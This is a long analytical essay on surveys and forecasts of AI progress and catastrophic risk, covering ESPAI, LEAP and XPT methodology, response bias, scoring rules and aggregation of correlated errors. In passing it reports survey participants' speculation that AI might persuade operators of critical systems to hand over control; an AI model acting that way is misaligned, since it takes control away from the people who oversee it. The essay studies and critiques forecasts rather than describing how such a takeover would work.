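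Surveying several groups lets the organisers test whether the choice of experts matters. In the first three waves the choice made little difference, as the four expert groups' forecasts rarely differed by a statistically significant amount. Experts and superforecasters also mostly agreed, although experts tended to expect somewhat more progress. The public expected less. For example, the median expert predicted that generative AI would assist with 18% of US work hours in 2030, while the median member of the public predicted 10%.

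Each survey has five or six forecasting questions, and the institute plans to run one about every month for at least three years. For quantities such as the share of work hours, panelists give a median, a 25th percentile and a 75th percentile. They think the result has a one-in-four chance of falling below the 25th percentile and the same chance of exceeding the 75th. Each question comes with resolution rules and, where possible, past data. The median expert spent 44 minutes on each of the first three surveys, and the median superforecaster spent 90. AI Impacts estimates that ESPAI took 16 minutes.

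Experts receive about $167 per survey, superforecasters about $83 and members of the public $8. Panelists can also win prizes for well-argued explanations and for accuracy. For accuracy, the organisers use proper scoring rules, which give people their best expected score when they report what they really believe. The best known is the Brier score. If someone gives an event the probability p, the penalty is (1 − p)² if it happens and p² if it does not. For a person who really believes the probability is q, the expected penalty is

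q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

The last term does not depend on the answer, so the penalty is smallest when p = q. Someone who believes an event is 60% likely expects a penalty of 0.24 for saying so and 0.40 for claiming to be certain. ESPAI has no penalty for exaggerated answers.

### What changed in nine months

LEAP's repeated question about AI's effect on society by 2040 uses the Technological Richter Scale, which the statistician Nate Silver devised to rank inventions. Credit cards are at level 7 ("technology of the decade"), electricity at level 8 ("of the century") and agriculture at level 9 ("of the millennium"). A group of 264 experts and superforecasters answered the question in both the first wave (mid-2025) and Wave 8 (April and May 2026).

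According to the Forecasting Research Institute, the superforecasters' average rose from 7.50 to 7.89, about twice the increase among experts, which narrowed the gap between the two groups from 0.36 to 0.17 of a level. The public's average rose only from 7.18 to 7.25.

Because the same people answered twice, the organisers can also see how individual answers changed. About three quarters of participants stayed within one level of their earlier answer, while 15% rose by more than a level and 11% fell by more than that. A fair number of people changed their minds substantially, and many of those changes cancelled out, so the small average increase does not mean that everyone became slightly more impressed by AI. Two surveys of different people could show only the change in the average, and that change might come from who happened to answer.

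In Wave 8, LEAP asked experts and superforecasters how likely it was that most of its panelists would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. Both groups gave an 80% chance. If that happened, the median superforecaster expected the agreement in 2047 and the median expert in 2050.

The order was the same on a nearer-term question. Superforecasters expected AI to reach an 80% success rate by 2028 on software tasks that take a human expert eight hours. Experts expected this by 2030 and the public by 2037. In the XPT, superforecasters had been more sceptical than experts about AI progress. LEAP's experts are a broader group than the XPT's, so superforecasters and experts may not have swapped places, but we can no longer assume that superforecasters expect slower progress.

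### What conditional forecasts add

People can make the same forecast for opposite reasons, and a conditional forecast helps to tell them apart. Suppose one economist thinks rapid AI progress is 10% likely and would raise economic growth to 6% a year, and another thinks it is 40% likely but would raise growth only to 3%. Both expect 2% growth otherwise:

- first economist: 0.1 × 6% + 0.9 × 2% = 2.4%
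- second economist: 0.4 × 3% + 0.6 × 2% = 2.4%

A survey that asked only about growth would conclude that they agree.

A team led by Karger used this approach in a 2026 study of 69 economists, 52 AI industry and policy experts, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public. Participants estimated the likelihood of slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by 2030, then forecast the economy under each scenario. According to *How fast is AI going to develop?*, a summary of the study in the investment newsletter Klement on Investing, AI experts and the public thought rapid progress somewhat more likely than superforecasters did, but the groups' answers were broadly similar.

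All the groups expected essentially no extra growth if AI progress is slow, and only 0.1 to 0.2 percentage points if it is moderate. They expected a substantial boost if progress is rapid, though only people in the AI industry expected growth above 4% a year. Participants also disagreed especially widely about the rapid scenario. Some thought AI would come to dominate the whole economy, and others thought it could become extremely capable without changing growth much. Better evidence about when AGI will arrive would therefore leave much of the disagreement about economic effects unresolved.

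The XPT's organisers used the same method on extinction risk in a survey after the tournament. Among those who replied, the median superforecaster put the chance of AI extinction by 2100 at 0.225%, or 1% assuming AGI arrives by 2070. The AI experts' median was 2%, or 6% with the same assumption. The experts' estimate was about nine times the superforecasters' without the assumption and six times with it, so most of the disagreement was about what would happen after AGI arrived.

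LEAP's Wave 9, in May and June 2026, covered global catastrophe, again defined as the death of more than 10% of people within five years. The conditional figures below are from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), and the unconditional ones are from the institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026).

| Median expert probability of a catastrophe caused by AI | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
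|---|---|---|---|
| If AI progress to 2030 is slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| No assumption about progress | 0.3% | 2% | 5% |
| If AI progress to 2030 is rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

In the slow scenario, AI is only a capable assistant, while in the rapid one it matches or surpasses the best people at mental and physical work. Experts put the risk by 2050 or 2100 five times higher in the rapid scenario. They attributed about two thirds of all catastrophic risk this century to AI if progress is rapid, and about 30% if it is slow.

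The XPT's 12% comes from 30 AI specialists who joined a tournament about existential risk, while LEAP's experts include economists and policy researchers. LEAP's lower figure of 5% for 2100 is therefore not good evidence that experts have become less worried.

Superforecasters were sometimes more worried than experts in Wave 9. The median superforecaster gave a 70% chance that by 2050 an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion in damage, compared with 62% for experts and 35% for the public. Superforecasters may doubt extreme outcomes in particular rather than harm from AI in general.

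The fivefold difference between the scenarios does not prove that slowing AI down would cut the risk by four fifths. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* describes a known flaw in conditional forecasts. People want to know what an event would cause, but the forecasts cover only what the world will be like if the event occurs. A world with rapid AI progress might also have weaker regulation or fiercer competition between countries, and either could raise the risk on its own. In their written explanations, both optimists and pessimists said that fast progress leaves society less time to adapt, which suggests that panelists thought at least part of the difference was causal.

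Wave 10, in June and July 2026, covered possible benefits. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* reports that the median expert expected US life expectancy to reach 95 by 2100 with rapid AI progress and 85 with slow progress. With rapid progress, the median expert also expected advanced economies to grow by 5% a year in 2050, more than double the recent rate. But across most groups and scenarios, the median forecast for average life satisfaction worldwide was close to today's level.

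### Costs of a chosen panel

LEAP gives its organisers more influence over who takes part than ESPAI does. They listed 4,013 people, including later additions, and 280 of them (7%) completed a survey, about half ESPAI's response rate in 2023. Most of the other 59 experts presumably came through recommendations. People with ties to effective altruism, a movement in which many people work on risks from AI, made up 14% of those invited but 28% of those who took part. Employees of top AI labs made up 18% of those invited but only 8% of those who took part.

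The organisers correct for such differences by weighting. If they adjusted only for ties to effective altruism, each expert with such ties would count half as much (14/28) and everyone else about 1.2 times as much (86/72). In practice they adjust for several traits together, including age, experience and lab employment, and the main results hardly change, which suggests that imbalances in those traits don't distort the results much. But weighting works only if the lab employees who answered think like those who did not, and it cannot correct for a group that the organisers left off the lists.

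A panel that meets every month also loses people. The number of experts who completed the survey fell by 23% between the first and second waves, and by another 4% before the third. The 264 people compared in Wave 8 were about two thirds of the roughly 400 experts and superforecasters who took part in the first three waves. Comparing each person's answers with their own earlier ones prevents these losses from creating a false trend, but those who stayed may have changed their minds differently from those who left.

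The institute now also asks AI models similar questions, which they can answer in any number "without growing tired". In September 2026 the median forecast from four leading models was a 6% chance of an AI-caused catastrophe by 2050, three times the LEAP experts' figure. Asking models could replace some of the tedious work of forecasting, but it cannot show what experts believe.

Questions with strict rules can also miss what people care about. In Wave 9, experts forecast when the US, the UK or the EU would restrict the initial public release of an AI system on safety grounds, and the median expert gave a 50% chance by 2030. On 12 June 2026, two days after the survey closed, the US government suspended all foreign nationals' access to two of Anthropic's models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Many people would call that a major government restricting AI, but it did not count because Anthropic had already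 released the models. The rule makes the question easy to score, but a forecaster who expected tough government action gets no credit for the suspension.

For events with no obvious test, LEAP often uses metapredictions, or forecasts of how panelists will vote, which can confuse both panelists and readers. In *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, the blogger titotal showed that the institute had reported a forecast of how panelists would vote on AI progress as if it were the probability of rapid progress. The institute corrected its wording. The AGI question in Wave 8 will have a definite answer, but it will depend on who is still on the panel and what they are willing to call AGI.

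## The case against treating survey answers as forecasts

Some critics think experts don't have the information that surveys try to collect. If nobody knows when advanced AI will arrive or how dangerous it will be, a survey with a larger sample or more checkable questions will only record experts' guesses more carefully.

The fullest version of this case is *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), by Narayanan and Kapoor, researchers at Princeton. They object to governments acting on such forecasts, because a state that limits people's freedom owes them reasons, and a probability alone is not a reason. They don't object to the forecasts as an academic exercise.

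### Knowing the field and predicting it

Doing AI research and forecasting its results are different skills, and Sarma and colleagues note that there is no evidence on which matters more for predicting AGI. Narayanan and Kapoor would rather trust superforecasters, because earlier research found that people trained to combine many kinds of information and resist their own biases predict better than specialists. But they add that this training cannot help much when there is little evidence to work from.

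Narayanan and Kapoor base this partly on the explanations that participants wrote in the XPT. Hardly anyone used a quantitative model. Participants speculated, for example, that AI might persuade the operators of critical systems to hand over control, or that it might cool the planet because computers run faster in the cold. Narayanan and Kapoor don't object to such speculation, but they see no special knowledge in it that would make an expert's hunch better than anyone else's.

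ESPAI respondents don't have to explain their forecasts. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, criticized this in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*. He doubts that most respondents analyze the risks carefully, and they could hardly do so when the median time for the whole survey was 16 minutes.

The objection is weaker for questions close to respondents' daily work. Someone who trains language models probably knows more than most outsiders about what next year's models will do. That knowledge is much less useful for questions about every human task or about the survival of humanity.

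### Forecasts that nobody can score

AGI forecasters can't learn from quick feedback on their predictions, as weather forecasters can. Sarma and colleagues add that most older AGI predictions were informal and had vague targets. They also describe a "moving horizon", a tendency to place AGI 15 to 25 years away whenever the question comes up. The evidence for this pattern comes from a small dataset, and the ESPAI results fit it only in part. Respondents put HLMI 45 years away in 2016, 24 in 2023 and 18 in 2024.

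Narayanan and Kapoor list three ways to justify a probability to someone who doubts it. A forecaster can point to similar past events, as an insurer does with accidents among similar drivers. A forecaster can also use a reliable theory. Astronomers have recorded thousands of small asteroid impacts and can use physics to work out how often large ones should happen, even though nobody has seen one wipe out a civilisation. Extinction caused by AI has no similar past events and no such theory, which leaves only the third way, the forecaster's own track record.

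For rare events, a track record reveals very little. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine one forecaster who always gives the true probability and another who does the same but never goes below 1%, so that a one-in-a-million risk becomes one in a hundred. Let ε be this lower limit. Under a logarithmic scoring rule, which punishes confident mistakes especially hard, their average scores differ by only about ε² per forecast. Under the Brier score they differ by about ε³. Luck produces a variance of about 0.1 in either case, so the number of forecasts needed to tell the two apart is roughly

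1/ε⁴ (logarithmic) or 1/ε⁶ (Brier)

With ε = 0.01, each person would have to make a hundred million or a trillion forecasts. So many are needed partly because the two forecasters answer different questions. If they answered the same ones, much of the luck would cancel out and about 100,000 would be enough. The XPT had 45 shorter-range questions.

This is a strong objection to trusting anyone's estimate of extinction risk, but a much weaker one to trusting dates for HLMI, where the probabilities are not tiny. Narayanan and Kapoor agree with LEAP's organisers that someone who has correctly predicted when AI would reach various milestones will probably do well on later ones.

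Molly Hickman, who worked at the forecasting site Metaculus, replied to them in *A case for nuanced risk assessment* (2024) that many other serious risks, such as nuclear escalation, also lack a useful set of past cases, and that people still have to judge those risks. On 15 December 2021, when an article in *Foreign Policy* argued that Russia probably wouldn't attack Ukraine, Metaculus forecasters gave an invasion a 34% chance. They raised this to 45% by late January and 70% by 11 February, 13 days before the invasion. The example shows that probabilities can be useful for an unusual event. However, those forecasters had fresh news every day and learned the answer within three months, unlike people forecasting extinction by 2100.

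Hickman's better point is that the critics make forecasts too. Narayanan and Kapoor write that restricting AI development would probably increase existential risk, and they have no set of past cases to base that on either. They say that the burden of proof falls on whoever wants to restrict people's freedom. That may be a good principle for a government, but it doesn't make their prediction more reliable.

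### Answers that contradict each other

People with a settled belief should give about the same answer when the wording of a question changes. In 2023, ESPAI respondents expected HLMI by 2047 but full automation of labor (FAOL) only by 2116, although the two definitions are close. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *AI Impacts Survey* that the contrast "makes no sense".

AI Impacts randomly split respondents into the two groups that gave these answers. If the profession had a settled view, the groups' answers would not be 69 years apart. Many respondents probably formed an opinion while reading the question.

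Mowshowitz still finds the survey useful. He thinks 2047 is a reasonable answer, if rather late, and treats 2116 as meaningful only in comparison with other surveys that use the same wording. But readers who take this approach will tend to keep whichever date already seemed plausible to them, and so learn little from the survey. The direction of change is more informative, because both dates moved earlier between 2022 and 2023.

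### When errors cancel

Grace notes that wide disagreement among respondents does not show that their average is unreliable. Narayanan and Kapoor see no reason why averaging should help if most forecasters share the same biases. They also worry that an average of many guesses looks like a measurement. They call such numbers "misinformative" and think policymakers should ignore them.

People do see these numbers without knowing where they came from. In September 2026, Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* described an online panic after millions of people learned that AI researchers discuss extinction odds of 10%, 20% or more. Its companion explainer, *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026), included a warning that people who give such odds are "just giving you their gut feeling".

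According to *Enhancing the Wisdom of the Crowd With Cognitive-Process Diversity*, averaging a large crowd's judgments helps a lot if they are independent but very little if they are heavily correlated.

Suppose that each respondent's date for HLMI is off by about 20 years (one standard deviation) for purely personal reasons. If these errors are independent, the average of N dates is off by about 20/√N years. With the 1,714 usable HLMI answers from ESPAI 2023, that is about half a year. Now suppose the whole profession also shares an error of about 10 years, perhaps because everyone underestimates the effect of investment. The average is then off by about

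√(10² + 20²/1,714) ≈ 10 years

Averaging many experts' answers removes almost all of their individual errors but does not reduce an error they all share. The Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI) averages probability curves rather than dates, but if every curve is ten years too late, the average curve is too.

Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026), in *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, use a standard formula for how many independent guesses a crowd is worth. If ρ is the shared part of the error variance, then

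effective number = N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

In the example, ρ = 10²/(10² + 20²) = 0.2. Ten respondents are equivalent to about 3.6 independent guesses, and 1,714 are equivalent to about 5, which is the upper limit for any sample size.

Fortuna and Bertalanič tested 15 language models on quantities that can only be estimated. Error shared by a model's repeated answers typically made up about 91% of the error variance, and averaging 30 answers from the same model typically reduced the error by only 1.7%. Three rounds of debate brought the answers much closer together without reducing the shared error. The percentages don't apply to expert surveys, because human experts differ from one another far more than repeated answers from one model do. But the debate result is still a warning against treating agreement as accuracy.

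Studies of people have also had mixed results. *On the efficacy of the wisdom of crowds to forecast economic indicators* (2022) cites three experiments in which the average guess missed the length of a paper strip by 1.8%, the number of candies in a jar by 16.5% and the number of pages in a book by 28.4%. *Wisdom of crowds* (2020) used a long-running US survey of professional economic forecasters to test several statistical explanations for why crowds are accurate, and the data supported none of them.

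AI researchers could easily share an error. Narayanan and Kapoor suggest that people often enter the field because they believe AI can change the world, and then hear the same message from colleagues. ESPAI's results also suggest that much of the error is shared. The combined HLMI date moved from 2060 to 2047 in little over a year, far more than chance would explain. Whenever HLMI arrives, at least one of those dates will have been off by more than six years, and a larger sample would not have corrected the error.

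Averaging is still better than quoting one person, which is the most common alternative. In *When Is a Crowd Wise?*, Davis-Stober, Budescu and colleagues (2014) call a crowd wise if its combined estimate has a smaller expected squared error than a randomly chosen member's. They found that crowds are almost always wise in this sense, even when their members are biased. They also reanalysed a sports-betting experiment in which the crowd was not especially accurate but still beat the individuals in it. In the HLMI example, a single respondent would typically be off by 22 years, compared with 10 for the average. So 2047 is probably a better guide than one famous researcher's opinion, though it could still be far off.

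Davis-Stober and colleagues also show that adding a less skilled member who makes different mistakes can improve a crowd's forecasts more than adding a more skilled one who makes the same mistakes as everyone else. This favours LEAP's mix of economists, policy specialists and computer scientists over surveying a few thousand more machine learning authors. But LEAP's groups mostly gave similar forecasts, so they may share many errors.

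### Objections to the extinction figures

Researchers have criticised ESPAI's risk figures more harshly than its dates. Dietterich read the 2023 questions, declined to answer them and told Scientific American that many of them were written from "the AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective". For some questions, respondents must assume that someone will eventually build HLMI, and Dietterich thinks almost any answer to those could support an alarming conclusion.

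This fairly describes the question about HLMI's long-run impact. But the three questions about extinction or similar disempowerment don't include that assumption, and their medians were as high or higher. Grace also points out that half of respondents saw questions about everyday risks, such as misinformation and inequality, before the survey mentioned extinction.

Tim van Erven, a machine learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, took part in the AI Impacts survey and later regretted it. He objected that it asks about extinction without giving a mechanism, and is vague about what the AI could do and when. AI Impacts has a good reason not to name a mechanism, because doing so would leave out every other route to disaster. But two people who both answer 5% may be imagining different events, and nobody can examine their reasoning.

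Sundin's *No, 50% of AI researchers don't believe there is a 10% risk* criticized how campaigners quoted the 2022 survey. The claim that half of AI researchers see at least a 10% chance of extinction came from 162 answers, though 4,271 people were invited to take the survey. The number was small mainly because, as in 2023, only some respondents saw that version of the question. But Sundin is right that the campaigners picked the more alarming of two similar questions. The other, which covered every way AI might cause extinction, had a median answer of 5%.

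Sundin also compares the survey to asking the Wright brothers in 1903 how safe a jumbo jet would be. They could have imagined such a plane, but they had no design to assess.

None of this undermines Grace's main reply, that the survey refutes the claim that nobody in AI is worried, because that reply concerns what researchers believe. Surveys have been used similarly before. After Oren Etzioni argued from his own survey that few experts saw AI as a threat, MIT Technology Review's *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence* countered with answers from the most-cited authors in Müller and Bostrom's survey. More than half of those who answered gave at least a 15% chance that human-level AI would be bad or extremely bad for humanity. Only 29 answered, but refuting the claim that hardly any experts are worried doesn't require many respondents.

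Surveys can also correct exaggeration in the other direction. Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* reports that existential risk was not among the top ten worries in a survey of AI researchers, and that malicious use was one of the most common, named by 11%.

Grace's other reply is that policy rests on guesses whether or not anyone publishes them. Narayanan and Kapoor would avoid this by choosing policies that work for a range of possible risks and do some good even if the risk is negligible. Hickman asks which range they mean. A policy that suits risks between zero and 0.1% may be badly inadequate at 10%, and someone has to decide whether 10% belongs in the range.

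### Trends, models, platforms and insiders

Anyone who ignores the dates that surveys forecast still needs some basis for planning. Sarma and colleagues compare the main alternatives in their review for RAND. Language models drafted most of its text under the researchers' direction, and it once misattributes Müller and Bostrom's easier definition of HLMI to ESPAI, so its details need checking.

One alternative is to measure a trend and extend it. METR found that the length of task AI agents could complete half the time doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. It estimated that length at nearly five hours for a model released in late 2025. At the same rate, three more doublings would bring it to about 40 hours, a working week, by about September 2027, or sooner if progress keeps speeding up. Anyone can check this kind of forecast as new measurements come in. But it assumes that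 the trend will continue, and nobody knows what length of task would correspond to HLMI.

Some questions, such as whether AI will cause human extinction, can't be forecast by extending a trend. The blogger titotal notes in *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain* that AI has caused too few deaths to give a useful trend line. Even a good trend line would describe current systems, while the worry is about future ones. Rejecting expert judgment about extinction therefore leaves no measured forecast to replace it.

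Explicit models try to connect measurable quantities to AGI. The best known is Ajeya Cotra's 2020 Biological Anchors model, which uses estimates of the brain's computing power to project when AI developers will have enough computing power to match it. A reader who disagrees can change an assumption and see how the date changes, which is impossible with a survey answer. But estimates of the brain's computing power differ by several orders of magnitude, and small changes in some assumptions move the date by decades. Sarma and colleagues add that no independent team has systematically tried to reproduce the results.

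Prediction platforms such as Metaculus react to news within days and have a good record on short-term, well-specified questions. Incentives are weaker for questions that span decades, since few people want to tie up money for that long, and a rich participant can move the price in a market with little trading. Platforms also need outcomes they can judge, so they often use easier ones. Narayanan and Kapoor report that in 2024 more than 1,300 Metaculus forecasters gave a combined 96% chance of "human-machine intelligence parity" before 2040. They agreed with the forecast because the question defined parity by graduate exams in mathematics, physics and computer science, but they didn't think it meant much for policy.

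People inside the leading companies see unreleased systems and internal data on how much AI speeds up research. In March 2025, Anthropic predicted "powerful AI systems" by late 2026 or early 2027. Such companies also back their expectations with money. According to Sarma and colleagues, big technology firms spend several hundred times as much on AI infrastructure each year as the most ambitious AI project of the 1980s boom received in a decade. But outsiders can't check the internal data, and a company that needs investors has reason to predict rapid progress. It may also spend heavily just to avoid falling behind a rival.

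| Source of the date | Earlier forecast | Later forecast |
|---|---|---|
| ESPAI (HLMI) | 2060, in 2022 | 2042, in 2024 |
| Metaculus (AGI, by its own criteria) | about 2070, in 2020 | about 2033, in early 2026 |
| Biological Anchors model | about 2050, in 2020 | about 2030, with newer data |

Sarma and colleagues rate the robustness of each kind of evidence, meaning its consistency and independence rather than its accuracy. They rate growth in computing power and investment high. They rate specific dates low, whatever method produced them, so replacing a survey's date with a model's would gain little.

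The review also gives a high rating to the general shift towards earlier dates, because surveys, platforms and models all show it. But it warns elsewhere that forecasters and AI companies share social networks and incentives, which can lead to correlated errors. If the three methods' errors had a correlation of 0.5, their agreement would be worth only one and a half independent sources.

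## Who counts as an expert, and who answers

A survey's result can depend heavily on who responds. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) describes a survey of the audience at a Harvard University event, which adapted a question from ESPAI about the chance that AI will cause human extinction or similar disempowerment. Before the event, the median answer was in the range of 40% to 60%, compared with 5% among the AI researchers in ESPAI 2023. The comparison is imperfect because the Harvard survey changed the wording slightly, asked people to choose a range instead of writing in a number, and took place more than two years later. But these differences probably don't explain the whole gap, since people who attend such an event are likely to be more worried than most.

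Who answers an expert survey depends on whom the organisers invite and which of those people choose to respond. ESPAI's defenders want an invitation rule that anyone can check, while LEAP's organisers prefer to pick people policymakers would consult. Sceptics doubt that any group knows enough for the choice of invitees to matter.

### What each group can know

| Group | What they can judge from their own work | What they mostly cannot |
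|---|---|---|
| Authors at AI conferences | Which methods work, and how fast their own area has moved | Demand from customers, and political reactions |
| Employees of leading AI companies | Unreleased systems, and how much AI speeds up research | Rivals' unreleased systems, and effects outside the industry |
| Members of an AI association | The field as a whole, including its older methods | The newest large models, unless they work on them |
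| Economists | How fast firms adopt a technology, and how it affects output and wages | What future systems will be able to do |
| Policy specialists | How governments and international bodies are likely to act | What future systems will be able to do |

The right group therefore depends on the question. ESPAI tells respondents to consider feasibility and ignore adoption, so economists would have little to add. LEAP asks what share of US work hours generative AI will assist in 2030, which depends on employers as much as on the models, so economists belong on that panel. No group's daily work makes it expert on when machines will do every task better and more cheaply than people, so the choice of group there mainly determines whose opinion the survey records. None of this shows whether any group has forecast better than the others.

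An invitation rule can also leave out relevant people. Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, complained to Scientific American that ESPAI's venues include no conference on AI ethics, such as FAccT or AIES. This omission matters little for the HLMI date but more for ESPAI's questions about misinformation, bias and inequality, which authors at those conferences study directly.

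ESPAI also has trouble reaching company employees, who know most about the newest systems. Grace and colleagues found that in 2023 people who worked in industry were only 61% as common among respondents as among non-respondents. In the 2024 round, according to Portfolio, the organisers thought the sample probably had too few researchers from the leading companies, because those companies publish less and less at the venues where the survey gets its contact addresses. A higher response rate would fix only the first problem, because the second comes from people never being invited.

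SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* reports that Palisade Research, a non-profit, has recorded 22 interviews and published 12, all with current or former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Anthropic. Geoffrey Irving, who has worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, put the chance of human extinction at about one half, and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind put it at 10% or more. Palisade acknowledges that it found people through its own contacts, that those with something to say were more likely to agree to an interview, and that members of safety teams are overrepresented. The interviews show how some insiders reason, which is hard to learn from a questionnaire, but we can't use them to estimate how many of their colleagues agree.

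People who study a danger professionally raise a similar difficulty. In the XPT, 15 experts on existential risk in general gave a median of 4.75% for extinction from AI by 2100, compared with 3% for AI experts and 2% for specialists in nuclear and biological risks. The groups were so small that chance could explain the order. But someone who studies extinction for a living has probably read more of the arguments than anyone else, and probably chose the job because the danger already seemed serious. A high estimate from such a person could reflect knowledge, self-selection or both.

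### How far non-respondents could move a result

Even if the list of experts is perfect, some may not reply. The most cautious way to handle their missing answers is to assume nothing about them and calculate the lowest and highest results they could produce.

Let r be the response rate, s the share of respondents who hold a view and u the unknown share of non-respondents who hold it. The share among everyone invited is then

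r × s + (1 − r) × u

In ESPAI 2023, 15% of the people invited responded, and 58% of respondents gave extremely bad outcomes from high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) a probability of at least 5%. Among everyone invited, the share who held that view could be anywhere from about 9% (0.15 × 58%), if no non-respondent held it, to about 94% (9% + 85%), if every non-respondent did.

These bounds are always 1 − r apart, here 85 percentage points, regardless of the number of answers. If AI Impacts had invited ten times as many authors and 15% had still responded, the ordinary margin of error would have shrunk by two thirds, but the bounds would have stayed the same.

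Neither extreme is at all likely. It is more useful to ask how different the non-respondents would have to be to overturn a particular claim. The claim that most researchers see at least a 5% chance of an extremely bad outcome fails if u is below about 49%:

(0.50 − 0.15 × 0.58) / 0.85 ≈ 0.49

So the majority would disappear if non-respondents were about nine points less likely than respondents to hold this view. An earlier result suggests the majority could be this fragile. Grace and colleagues report that the median probability of an extremely bad outcome was 2% in the 2019 survey by Zhang and colleagues, which also went to NeurIPS and ICML authors and had a 20% response rate. The median was 5% in the 2016, 2022 and 2023 ESPAI rounds.

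A 15% response rate is a problem, though not an unusual one. Grace and colleagues cite an analysis of 199 surveys in which the median rate was 26%, and surveys sent to more than 20,000 people could expect only about 10%. ESPAI's rate has fallen from 22% in 2016 to 17% in 2022, 15% in 2023 and 10% in 2024. The median estimate for extinction or similar disempowerment doubled in 2024, when the rate was lowest, so a change in who answered may have contributed to the increase.

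### What ESPAI's checks can exclude

AI Impacts has looked for signs that its respondents are unusual. Each check makes some kinds of bias less likely and leaves others open.

In 2023, 95% of the people who answered any question finished the survey, which suggests that few sceptics quit when they reached the questions about extinction. Katja Grace argues in the *FAQ* from AI Impacts that if so few left on seeing these questions, few are likely to have stayed away because they expected them. This argument is reasonable but not conclusive, because people who have started a survey with a $50 reward have a good reason to finish it.

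Another 492 people opened the survey and left without answering anything. They could have seen at most three pages, and only the third mentioned extinction. Even if all 492 would have given less than 5%, and the remaining non-respondents resembled the respondents, the share giving at least 5% would fall only from 58% to about 56%. More than 15,000 people never opened the survey, and we can't learn anything about them from completion rates.

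A second check compares traits. Grace and colleagues used public information to compare random samples of 369 respondents and 589 non-respondents. Besides the shortage of people from industry, they found that:

- women were 66% as common among respondents as among non-respondents;
- people with at least 1,000 citations were 69% as likely to respond as the average person invited;
- people in Asia were 84% as likely to respond.

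The shortage of highly cited researchers fits a guess Mitchell made to Scientific American. She had ignored her own invitation, and suspected that people who had fewer emails to answer or were more eager to be heard would be more likely to respond, which would favour junior researchers. Respondents' citation counts had no significant effect on the dates they gave for HLMI, but each group compared had only about 60 people, too few to detect a modest difference.

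Such comparisons also help estimate the size of a bias. Respondents who studied as undergraduates in Asia expected HLMI 11 years earlier than the others, and they made up about 39% of those who gave a date. At 84% of the average response rate, they would be about 46% of the people invited. Correcting for this would make the average forecast earlier by roughly 0.07 × 11 years, or less than a year. The shortage of women matters even less, because only about one in ten of the people invited were women, though those who answered expected less extreme outcomes in both directions.

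But comparing the traits of respondents and non-respondents can't reveal differences of opinion between people who share those traits. Two professors of the same age, country and citation count may disagree about whether AI risk is a serious subject, and that disagreement may determine which of them replies.

The third check addresses critics' suspicion that invitations naming organisations known for their concern about AI risk attract worried respondents. In 2022, Grace sent invitations with different combinations of names and logos, including Oxford University, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, AI Impacts and none at all. The logos all brought similar response rates of 8% to 9% before reminders. Grace concedes that this was not a careful experiment, since other parts of the emails varied too. A logo could also change the answers without changing the response rate, by attracting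 some worried researchers and putting off an equal number of sceptics. To rule this out, AI Impacts would have to compare the answers that each version of the invitation produced.

The fourth check is the strongest. The median was 5% both among respondents who had thought little about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines and among all respondents. Only 10.3% chose the top answer, that they had thought "a great deal" about these impacts, which suggests that at most about a tenth of respondents came from the AI safety community.

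This check doesn't address sceptics who decline the survey, since people who have thought hard about the subject and consider it a distraction would be missing from both groups. It also raises a problem for using the 5% as a forecast. People who chose the lowest answer, "very little", which came with the example "I can't remember thinking about this", may be free of one kind of bias, but they have hardly any basis for a probability.

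There is a little direct evidence about deliberate refusals. In 2024, AI Impacts gave people who didn't want to take part a link to explain why, and 12 did. Two of them said, among other reasons, that they feared such research could help people who want to slow AI down, or draw attention to long-term risks at the expense of present ones. Grace thinks such refusals might account for at most 10% of non-respondents, and probably fewer. If 10% of non-respondents were sceptics who would all have given less than 5%, and the rest resembled the respondents, the share giving at least 5% would be 53%. If two in twelve non-respondents were such sceptics, the share would be just under 50%.

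The checks make it reasonable to assume that non-respondents are within about ten points of respondents on this question. The share among everyone invited would then be between about 50% and 66%. That range is much narrower than 9% to 94%, but it rests on judgement and would not convince a determined sceptic. Grace suggests a better test, offering some people far more than $50 to respond. If a much larger share of that group responded and their answers matched everyone else's, people who need persuading would probably resemble those who don't.

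### A larger survey with a lower response rate

A team at University College London (UCL) rejects the idea that AI researchers should act as forecasters. Its own survey asked researchers about their attitudes and worries, partly in the same words as surveys of the British public. The team published all its questions, with commentary on the answers, in the UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation's *Visions, values, voices* (2025). O’Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) then published a narrower paper on risks and worries, *What are AI researchers worried about?* They wanted to know whether a public debate dominated by a few powerful voices reflects what researchers think. They criticise ESPAI for treating respondents as if they had special knowledge of the future, and argue that asking for probabilities hides how varied and uncertain researchers' views are.

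They also define the field more broadly. The team collected 43,325 papers on artificial intelligence, machine learning, computer vision and language from arXiv, a preprint site where researchers post papers without waiting for a journal. These papers had 165,226 authors, including scientists who apply AI in other fields and social scientists who study it. In June 2024 the team wrote to 99,516 of these authors, chosen at random, and later sent two reminders, without paying anyone to take part.

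The response rate depends on who counts as a respondent. O'Donovan and colleagues report 7.6%, counting all 7,595 people who started the survey. Of these, 5,318 finished, or 5.3% of those invited. The team then kept only the 4,260 who had also ticked a consent box, or 4.3%, which matches the 4% that AI Impacts gives in its criticism of the survey. ESPAI's 15% counts people who answered at least one question, and counting everyone who opened the survey would raise it to about 18%. ESPAI's rate is higher than O'Donovan's by either measure.

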